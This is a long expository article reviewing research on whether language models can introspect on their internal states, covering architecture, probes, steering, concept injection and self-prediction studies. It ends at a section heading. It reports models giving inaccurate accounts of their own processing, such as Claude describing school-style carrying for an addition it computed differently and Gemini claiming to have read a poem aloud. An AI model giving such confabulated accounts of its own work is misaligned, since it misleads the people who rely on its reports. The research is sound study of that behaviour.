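# Whether language models can introspect on some of their computations but not others

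## How a language model computes and which of its states a later answer can reach

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants built on such models readily answer questions about themselves, such as how they solved a problem, how sure they are, or what they were "thinking". Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether these answers depend on what is going on inside the network. In people, introspection roughly means knowing one's own mental states by attending to them. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some experts connect it closely with consciousness and others think it is an elaborate illusion. With a language model, researchers can at least inspect and change the internal states in question. There may still be no single yes or no answer, because a model has many kinds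 of internal state and its answers might depend on some of them and not on others. The way the network's parts are connected partly determines which states its answers could depend on.

### From text to vectors

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, with "Dallas" ninth and "is" tenth. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2 and 5,120 in OLMo 3 32B, a newer model with public weights.

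The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that GPT-2 and 64 in OLMo 3 32B. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a much longer list of hidden units, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

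```
m     = h + Attention(h here and at all earlier positions)
h_new = m + MLP(m)
```

The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it central to a now standard way of analysing these models, which treats it as a channel that every component reads from and adds to. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position, so the residual stream at "Dallas" after layer 20 is an activation. It equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to 20 have added at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. At the tenth position, "Austin" should have the highest probability. The software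 picks a token, appends it to the text as position eleven, and runs the layers again for the new position.

The vector at "is" gets its information about Dallas through attention. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. At "is", the head compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones, and weights each position by how well its key matches. The weights add up to one. The head then sums the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream at "is". The keys and values of a position never change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache for use at every later position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes information in such a model as moving up through the layers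 along the residual stream and across the text along the attention heads.

The Dallas prompt does not mention Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of Texas that became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The representation therefore affects the output without appearing in the text, which makes it a good test case for what a later self-report could draw on.

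### Reading activations and writing to them

To find out whether an activation contains some information, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation as input. They might collect activations from several hundred prompts about Texan and Californian cities, fit one weight to each number in the activation, and check whether the weighted sum gives the right state on prompts not used in the fitting. If it does, the activation contains the information in an easily extracted form. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model may never use what the probe finds, since a stream can carry information left over from earlier processing. An elaborate probe can score well even on noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score. A poor score doesn't prove that the information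 is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

The logit lens reads a guess at the next word from a model's middle layers, and it needs no training. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) took the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final vector into a next-word prediction and applied it to the vectors of middle layers. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones improved on them. After "an aut", for example, the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it introduces a learned correction for each layer to fix this. A more recent relative, the Jacobian lens,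 estimates which words an activation tends to promote anywhere later in the output. Researchers call the part of the activations that it picks out the J-space.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, which is simpler than reading them. Researchers multiply a vector v by a strength α and add it to the stream, so that h becomes h + αv. They usually get v by subtracting one average activation from another. For example, they take the average over requests that a model refuses and subtract the average over similar requests that it grants, which gives a direction that can be used to make refusals more or less likely. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, which a probe alone cannot. It may also shift several things at once, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language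 Models*, used steering to test introspection by adding the vector of a concept and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

### The routes from a state to a later report

Suppose the model has written "Austin" and the user asks which state it had in mind. The model computes its answer at a later position, perhaps the thirtieth, while its representation of Texas is in a middle layer at an earlier position. The keys and values computed from that earlier residual stream are still in the cache, so an attention head at the thirtieth position can match the keys and copy information from the values into its own stream. The architecture therefore gives a language model access to its past beyond rereading its own words, contrary to what people sometimes claim.

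Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *Latent Introspection*. They applied a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the question. They had fixed the wording of that turn in advance, so the text was identical with and without steering. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the stored keys and values, and under some prompts the difference was large.

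Within the network, however, information moves only up through the layers and rightward through the text. If the wording of a report takes shape at layer 45 of 64, it can't draw on layers 46 to 64 at the same position, because they have not run yet. Those layers have run at earlier positions, but only the corresponding layers at the new position can read their keys and values. *information flow in transformers*, an undated post by nostalgebraist, describes the resulting trade-off: a state produced in a later layer has more computation behind it, but fewer layers remain to use it. If a state first appears after layer 60, only four layers remain to fetch it and turn it into words. Generating more tokens doesn't help, because later positions can still read the cached state only at that depth. The restriction exists so that the model can process all positions of a text in parallel during training.

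Later positions cannot read the output of the last layer directly, because no layer above it contains a head that could do so. The output affects them only through the token that the software picks. One choice from 50,257 carries less than 16 bits, and the token "Austin" is the same whether the model gave it 60 per cent or 99. In text that the user wrote, the output doesn't reach later positions at all, because the next token is already there and the software discards the model's prediction. The practical loss may be small, since nostalgebraist's evidence indicates that GPT-2's predictions often come close to their final form well before the last layer. Later positions can then read an approximate copy of the confidence figure. The emitted token is also the only thing that re-enters at the first layer, so a result computed in a late layer has to be put into words before the model can do much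 further work on it.

Components also compute quantities that they never pass on. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the residual stream the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. An attention head adds only the weighted sum of the values to that channel, not the weights it gives to "Dallas", "capital" and the other tokens. If two positions hold the same value vector, the head writes the same output whether it puts all its weight on one of them or splits it equally between them. Similarly, later layers receive only the single vector that an MLP's hidden units jointly add, not the units' individual activations. By the top of OLMo 3 32B, the stream is a sum of 129 vectors (one for the token, 64 from attention, 64 from MLPs) with no record of which came from where. A later layer might in principle recover an earlier head's attention pattern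 by redoing the head's calculation from what survives of the inputs, but it would have to have learned that head's function, and this would be closer to inferring the pattern than to reading it.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed during use, are further out of reach. The model uses them to multiply values in the stream, but no operation copies the weights themselves into it. The weights somehow store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and that fact appears in the activations when a prompt calls for it, but the weights that produced it do not. A model may still be able to state facts about its weights, such as how many layers it has, if its training text included them, just as it can state facts about other subjects.

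Some newer models restrict these routes further. In Meta's Muse Glimmer, three of every four layers let a token attend only to the latest 2,048 positions. Older information can still arrive by relay, with each layer passing it further along the text. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, show that with windows of W positions in all L layers, information can travel at most L(W − 1) positions. To test whether models use this relay, they placed a secret code early in a text, cut the cache down to the latest 512 positions, and asked for the code as a four-way multiple-choice question, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Once the code's own keys and values were unavailable, the code could survive only in the stored states of later tokens. Just after that point, Muse Glimmer answered correctly in 100 per cent of trials, Mistral 7B in 97, Llama 3.1 8B in 82, and two small Qwen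 models in 47 and 32. All five models had this relay available, but the small Qwen models gained little from it.

### What the wiring leaves open

A language model therefore cannot base an answer on directly reading its weights, its attention patterns or the exact output of its last layer, however capable it is. Later positions can still access most of the residual stream at most layers, but this access does not guarantee that the model can report those states.

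In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether information about a state reaches the place where a model forms its answer and whether the model can use it. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations of one by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation, and asked which sentence it was. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activation at the last token of the prompt. At a checkpoint early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. The architecture was the same throughout, and the trace of the disturbance reached the place where the model forms its answer long before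 the model could use it to answer correctly.

Some trace of a past state can reach later positions even without training. In networks with random weights and a stronger disturbance, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the disturbed sentence 31.5 per cent of the time right after the list and 21.5 per cent after another 256 tokens, against about 11 per cent without any disturbance. To report that state, a model also needs attention heads that retrieve the right information and later layers that convert it into the right words, and it has these only if training produced them. They may exist for one kind of state and not for another, so experiments have to test each kind separately. Rubin and colleagues also point out that a successful probe doesn't show which information the model used for its answer.

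### Why fluent self-description is weak evidence

Asking a model about its internal states does not settle whether it can introspect. Models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's own minds, in diaries, interviews, forum threads and worked solutions. A model that predicts this text well can produce similar descriptions where they fit. Later training favours replies that people rate highly, and neither process ordinarily checks statements about an internal state against the state itself.

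If someone asks the model how it arrived at "Austin", it may well reply that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The swap experiment of Lindsey and colleagues suggests that this is roughly what happened. But a model with no access to its Texas representation could give the same true answer, because anyone who knows basic US geography could work it out from the prompt. The reply would start to count as evidence of introspection if it changed when researchers changed the representation and left the text alone. Lindsey points out that conversation alone cannot separate genuine introspection from confabulation, the sincere-sounding invention of a plausible story. Ferrara (2026) likewise states in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a verbal report is behaviour and does not prove privileged access to the model's internal states.

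A model's denial can also be a poor guide to what its stored states contain. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their steered model whether it detected an injected thought, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent. After they added to the prompt a document arguing that models can introspect, the probability under the same kind of steering was 39.9 per cent, while false alarms on unsteered runs rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

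## What partial introspection means

Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection in a language model, even in simple cases. For example, they dispute whether a model is introspecting when it correctly infers from a sentence it has just written that its temperature setting was high.

### The temperature dispute

The sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A low temperature makes the top token nearly certain, and a high one gives unlikely tokens a real chance of being picked.

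In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. Their "lightweight" definition counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence's style, and the model inferred the temperature from the style.

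Comșa and Shanahan do not count another case as introspection. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They think the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can accurately report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this is not introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They reason that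 there is little point in asking a model about itself if anyone could get the same answer by reading its output.

They then repeated the elephant test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, each model saw a prompt and the sentence that it or another model had written in response, and judged the temperature. Models reflecting on their own temperature did no better than models judging another model's, and neither did better than chance. So even inferring temperature from style, which had worked in the Gemini examples, was not reliable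 across a wider set of prompts.

Temperature is an odd thing to test, though. As *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out, temperature affects how the software uses the model's probabilities, not anything inside the model. To sense it from the inside, a model would have to compare its earlier predictions with the tokens the software picked. A model could fail at this and still report a state in its middle layers.

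Partial introspection also means different things under the two definitions. Under the lightweight one, a model can introspect on anything that leaves a recognisable mark on its text, so it can introspect on largely the same things a reader could work out from that text. Under the stricter one, researchers have to check, for each state, whether the model identifies it better than an outsider could. Song and colleagues add that one might want to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, even if a model had a shortcut to them.

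### Which outsider?

The answer depends on who the outsider is. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) uses a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) gives the second model the same training and inference resources as the first, plus access to the first model's inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) limits the outsider to the input and output texts. Under its definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, and this outsider cannot reliably recover it.

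These choices matter when a model predicts its own behaviour by silently simulating it. Binder and colleagues asked models for the second letter of the country they would name next in a list. A model could work out the country without writing it down and then give its second letter. Researchers disagree about whether this is privileged access because they differ on whether an outsider is allowed to run the model. Li says it is not, because another model could run the same simulation of the first model and get the same answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say it is, because an outsider with only the prompt could not recover the country.

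### When is a state about another state?

Lindsey's definition, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
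- **Internality:** the influence doesn't run through the model's own output. If a model notices that its earlier replies were strange and concludes that a user has jailbroken it, it fails this criterion. So does the temperature report.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered something about its own state before or while describing it.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with an example. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would not have recognised the state before it said the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A concept vector for "love" should not by itself make the model more likely to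 answer "yes", so that answer seems to require some further step. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

Singh and colleagues doubt that correct reports can establish this last criterion. They require two things for introspection in the strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the report comes from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my answer was a guess". To show that accuracy is not enough, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If interventions usually make the vector longer, the rule would be right most of the time. It would also be causally connected to the activations and would not need to read any output. But it would react to length, and nothing in it would represent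 the activations as the model's own or as altered.

Singh and colleagues compare the difference between first-order and second-order computation to "reflection" in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every layer of a language model takes hidden states as input, so doing so is not enough to make a computation second-order. They would count it as stronger evidence if a signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality, and if other parts of the network used it as information about processing, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal's supposed meaning from whatever triggers it. For an alarm triggered by vector length, they would test long vectors without an intervention and interventions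 that leave the length unchanged. Singh and colleagues concede that none of this is a direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

Lindsey's definition explicitly allows for partial introspection. It is "not binary", and a model might meet it for only some components of its state and only in some contexts. The second-order condition could also hold for one state but not another, but it is hard to test, so a claim about partial introspection needs a simpler starting point.

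### Access to one variable

Let z be some quantity that a model's activations determine, such as whether its Texas representation is active or which of nine sentences researchers disturbed. The model has access to z if, with the text held fixed, changing z changes the report to match. For two different values a and b:

```
P(report says a | same text, z set to a)  >  P(report says a | same text, z set to b)
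```

In the Dallas example, if the model said after the swap that it had California in mind, that would be evidence of access. If it said "banana", its report would depend on the activations but would not describe this variable. The report should also stay the same when researchers change something other than z. This definition covers Lindsey's first three criteria but not the fourth.

The text has to stay fixed because the text and the weights determine the activations, apart from small numerical differences between computers. In an ordinary run, an outsider with the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore calculate any z, and any correct report of z might have been worked out from the text.

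Researchers have two ways around this. They can intervene, as in the example above. Once they have added a vector to the activations, the text no longer determines z, so someone who doesn't know about the intervention cannot compute it with any amount of computing power. But Lindsey warns that injecting concepts puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training or normal use. Researchers can instead limit the outsider's computation, as Song and colleagues and Li do. This lets them study natural states, but a better outsider might later remove the model's advantage.

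A variable can also drive a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as the weights "Gregor Samsa" might give to the noise and price of washing machines. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state these weights, which it had never seen written down. At one point in training, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights.

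Whether a model has access can depend on small details of the test. In the nine-sentence test of Rubin and colleagues, the released model named the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7 per cent of the time when they added an equally strong one, relative to typical activations, at layer 6. Someone who tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the model was poor at locating disturbances in general. Anyone claiming that a model lacks access to z should therefore specify the layer, strength and prompt they tested.

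### What makes introspection partial

Introspection is partial if a model has access to some variables but not others under comparable conditions. A model's failure to report a variable is evidence about its introspection only if the variable is present strongly enough in its activations for a report to be possible.

There are reasons to expect introspection to be partial. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a possible "patchwork introspective ability", in which separate mechanisms, such as different attention heads, give access to separate states. Lindsey found that two of the introspective behaviours in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network, while another was most sensitive to changes in an earlier layer. This suggests that the behaviours do not all use the same mechanism.

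*Masked by Consensus* (2026) found a similar division in what activations contain. It tested whether a model's own internal representations predict the correctness of its answers better than other models' representations do. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own representations were consistently better predictors for factual questions but no better for mathematics. This result concerns information inside the model, which the model might still be unable to report.

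Four other situations can look like partial introspection.

A model might be able to introspect on all of its internal states, but unreliably, detecting each one on some trials and missing it on others.

A model might register a state without reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concepts into two large open models and examined trials on which the models denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the logit lens often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the difference shrank in the late layers. If "yes" there reflects detection, these models had some introspective access that did not show in their answers. A model could even have access to all its states but suppress reports of some of them.

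Or the model might have access only to a coarse summary. In the same experiments, the models often reported correctly that something had been injected but named the wrong concept. Three-quarters of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what. Such a model has access to one variable, whether something unusual has happened, but not to the identity of the concept. This is different from having access to some concepts but not others.

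Finally, a model might have no access to its computations. Its reports would then come from the text, its training or the side effects of the intervention, and they could still sometimes be right.

### One average, two explanations

An average success rate cannot distinguish partial access from unreliable access. Lindsey injected 50 concepts into Claude Opus 4.1, and at the best layer and strength, the model detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. The following example is invented but uses similar numbers.

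Suppose researchers inject each of 50 concepts 20 times, and the model succeeds on 200 of the 1,000 trials. One possibility is that every concept has a 20 per cent chance of success on every trial. The number of successes per concept then follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 20 × 0.2 = 4 and a variance of 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2. Most concepts would have between two and six successes, and only about 1 per cent would have none. Another possibility is that the model has perfect access to 10 concepts, which would have 20 successes each, and no access to the other 40, which would have none. The mean is still 4, but the variance is 0.2 × (20 − 4)² + 0.8 × (0 − 4)² = 64.

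Real models would probably fall somewhere in between. If concept i has its own success probability pᵢ and trials are independent, then with an average probability of 0.2 the expected variance is

```
3.2 + 20 × 19 × Var(pᵢ)
```

If half the concepts had a success rate of 30 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, Var(pᵢ) would be 0.01 and the variance would be 7. Any variance clearly above 3.2 means the model does better on some concepts than on others.

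Detecting some injected concepts but not others does not alone establish partial introspection, because detection can vary for other reasons. Some vectors may disturb the model more than others, and some words may be easier to elicit. Lindsey reports that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and that it missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. The best strength also varied by concept, so part of the difference might disappear if researchers tuned the strength for each one.

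### Other ways to get a report right

A model might give a correct report by inferring the likely answer from the prompt or its own earlier output, as any other reader could. The temperature reports are one example. Singh and colleagues found another in tests where models predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models did.

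Yes-bias is a tendency, caused by the intervention itself, to answer "yes" whatever the question. It can occur only with certain kinds of prompt, so a few unrelated control questions may miss it. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on plain questions. But when they told Qwen that a researcher might have given it the feeling of having hands, 29 per cent of its answers under one injection setting reported detecting the feeling. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so the bias did not explain the whole effect.

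Causal bypass occurs when an intervention changes a model's report directly, without going through the state that the report describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) introduced the term in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They consider tests that ask a model to name an injected concept highly exposed to this problem, because a vector for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely anyway. They first thought that the answer "yes, I detect an injection" avoided the problem, since an "ocean" vector has nothing to do with injections. A commenter replied with an analogy about a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation, and so has the patient say that yes, she feels something, and it is an aardvark. A steered model might similarly say "yes" because that answer leads to mentioning the ocean. Lindsey then changed the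 prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18 per cent of 50 trials. This result makes the commenter's explanation less likely but doesn't rule out subtler kinds of bypass.

Anomaly detection means that a model detects something unusual without detecting that its own activations have changed. If an experiment has only normal trials and trials where an injection alters the activations, "something is unusual" and "my activations were altered" are true on the same trials, so accuracy cannot show which one the model is reporting. Singh and colleagues added trials with a strange prompt and no injection, and models often reported injections on those trials too.

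Researchers can also agree on what mechanism produces a report and still disagree about whether the report is introspective. For example, models trained to make risky choices may then describe themselves as risk-seeking. *skepticism about introspection in llms* suggests that a single representation, something like "the assistant likes risks", could produce both the choices and the description, and does not count this as introspection. Atkinson and colleagues treat such a shared cause as evidence that a self-report is grounded. If changing the shared representation changes both the choices and the description, the model has access to that representation in the sense defined above, though it may have no second-order representation of it. If training had changed the choices and the description separately, the report would be a case of causal bypass.

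### A hard case: sentiment classification

Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its hidden states when it classifies the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls that introspection. This is a problem for the definition of access. Take the review "The food was cold and the waiter was rude." If researchers push the model's sentiment representation towards "positive" and ask whether the review is positive, the model may well say yes. In that case, the answer changes with z while the text stays fixed. But the question is about the review, and the model answers it incorrectly.

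So the definition must also require that the report be about the state, and that the model can tell the state apart from what it represents. In the restaurant example, researchers could ask what the review says and whether anything in the model's processing conflicts with it. A model that only uses its sentiment representation would call the review positive and report no conflict. A model with access to the representation as its own state could report that the review is negative but that something in its processing represents it as positive.

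Lindsey tried something close to this, injecting an unrelated concept, such as "bread", over the tokens of a sentence while the model read it. All the Claude models tested performed well above chance both at repeating the sentence and at naming the concept when asked what they were thinking about. This required them to keep the injected concept separate from the text, which a model that only classifies sentiment does not have to do. But an injected vector can also directly cause a model to name the concept, as in the "love" example.

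## Knowing a result without knowing how it was computed

People can often say what they decided but not correctly explain why. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed studies in which a stimulus influenced people's behaviour. Some people did not know about the stimulus, some did not notice their own response, and some did not realise that the stimulus had affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order thought processes, and that they explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what usually causes what.

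Suppose a diner orders cold soup because the room is hot, and says she ordered it because soup is healthy. She is right about what she ordered, but her explanation could come from common beliefs about why people order soup, and a stranger might have given the same one. *Telling More Than We Can Know* quotes the psychologist Mandler, who wrote in 1975 that often "only the products of cognitive and mental processes are available".

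*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite Nisbett and Wilson's "stocking case", a classic experiment on how people explain their decisions, have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. If introspection covers only the choice and the considerations that came to mind, then overlooking an outside influence is not a failure of introspection. People also do fairly well in some later experiments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that the highest correlation yet found between the importance people say they give to the features of an option and the importance inferred from their choices is about 0.80.

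### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an attribution graph to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph maps which internal features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6.

The graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path computed the last digit exactly. In it, a "lookup table" feature, which responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

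Lindsey and colleagues also checked that the lookup feature affects what the model writes. The same feature was active in very different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

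The researchers then asked the model to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, using whatever method training happened to produce.

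This is good evidence that the explanation did not come from the computation, but it is only one answer about one sum. The graph is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues built it from a simplified stand-in for the model, and they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the mechanisms. The model could have done some carrying in the part they did not see, although the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer.

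The question was also ambiguous. "How did you get that?" is often a request to justify an answer, and the carrying method is a good justification of 95. It would be a better test to ask the model something more specific, such as whether it had formed a rough estimate of the sum before settling on the exact figure, and what that estimate was.

The model might do better on that question, because some parts of the computation are easier to access than others. The rough estimate and the last digit are intermediate results, which the model has to write into the residual stream in some form so that later layers can combine them. The rule that turns "6 and 9" into "ends in 5" is in the weights, which no later position can read. So a model could in principle report "about 92" without being able to observe how it got that estimate.

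A model also couldn't learn how it adds from its training text, because human writing describes how people add, and different models may add in different ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, a little like a clock face. A model that explains its arithmetic by imitating people would probably describe carrying digits, whatever method it actually used. Other kinds of explanation have a similar problem. Reasoning models often don't mention a hint in the prompt that changed their answer.

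### What a model would do and how it does it

Claude 3.5 Haiku might have been able to say in advance that its answer would end in 5, even though it could not describe how it would find the 5. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, have names for these two abilities. They write π for the model's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next word after a text s, and θ for the model's weights. For some function f, they then define:

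```
policy introspection:       the model can accurately compute f(π, s)
mechanistic introspection:  the model can accurately compute f(θ, π, s)
```

The model has to do this without writing out any reasoning first. In policy introspection, f might pick out the second word of the answer the model would give. In mechanistic introspection, f can also depend on the model's internals, such as its activations or circuits. Roughly, a question is about policy if someone could answer it by running the model many times and looking only at its outputs.

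Naphade and colleagues tested only policy introspection. In one task, they had a model reason in writing about ethical dilemmas with two options, ten times per dilemma, to see how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than the answers it gave when told to choose immediately, so it seems to have known something about what its reasoning would conclude. Across the benchmark, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues write that mechanistic introspection is very limited even in large models, but they left testing it to future work.

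### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested policy introspection in models that are now well out of date. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a hypothetical prompt: the answer's second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. Then they ran the model on the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They did not let the model write out any reasoning.

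Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore gave them further training (fine-tuning) on 30,000 examples of correct predictions about themselves. On types of prompt not included in that training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model might learn to predict its own behaviour just by picking up general patterns from the examples. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, although generally more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2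 per cent, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

Two further results are harder to explain as memorised patterns. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet on one task the trained Llama's predictions also roughly matched how often it gave its less likely answers. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

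But the ability was narrow. Models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their response. They could predict whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", but they had no advantage over other models. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of oneself.

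Binder and colleagues think the models may be silently simulating themselves, as in the earlier example of naming a country and giving its second letter. This would explain the failures on longer texts, because a model can't silently write a whole review before answering a question about it.

Self-simulation would also produce the split that the arithmetic case suggests between knowing a result and knowing how it was computed. A model that predicts its answer by running the usual computation needs access to the result, but doesn't need any information about how the computation works.

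### When a similar model does just as well

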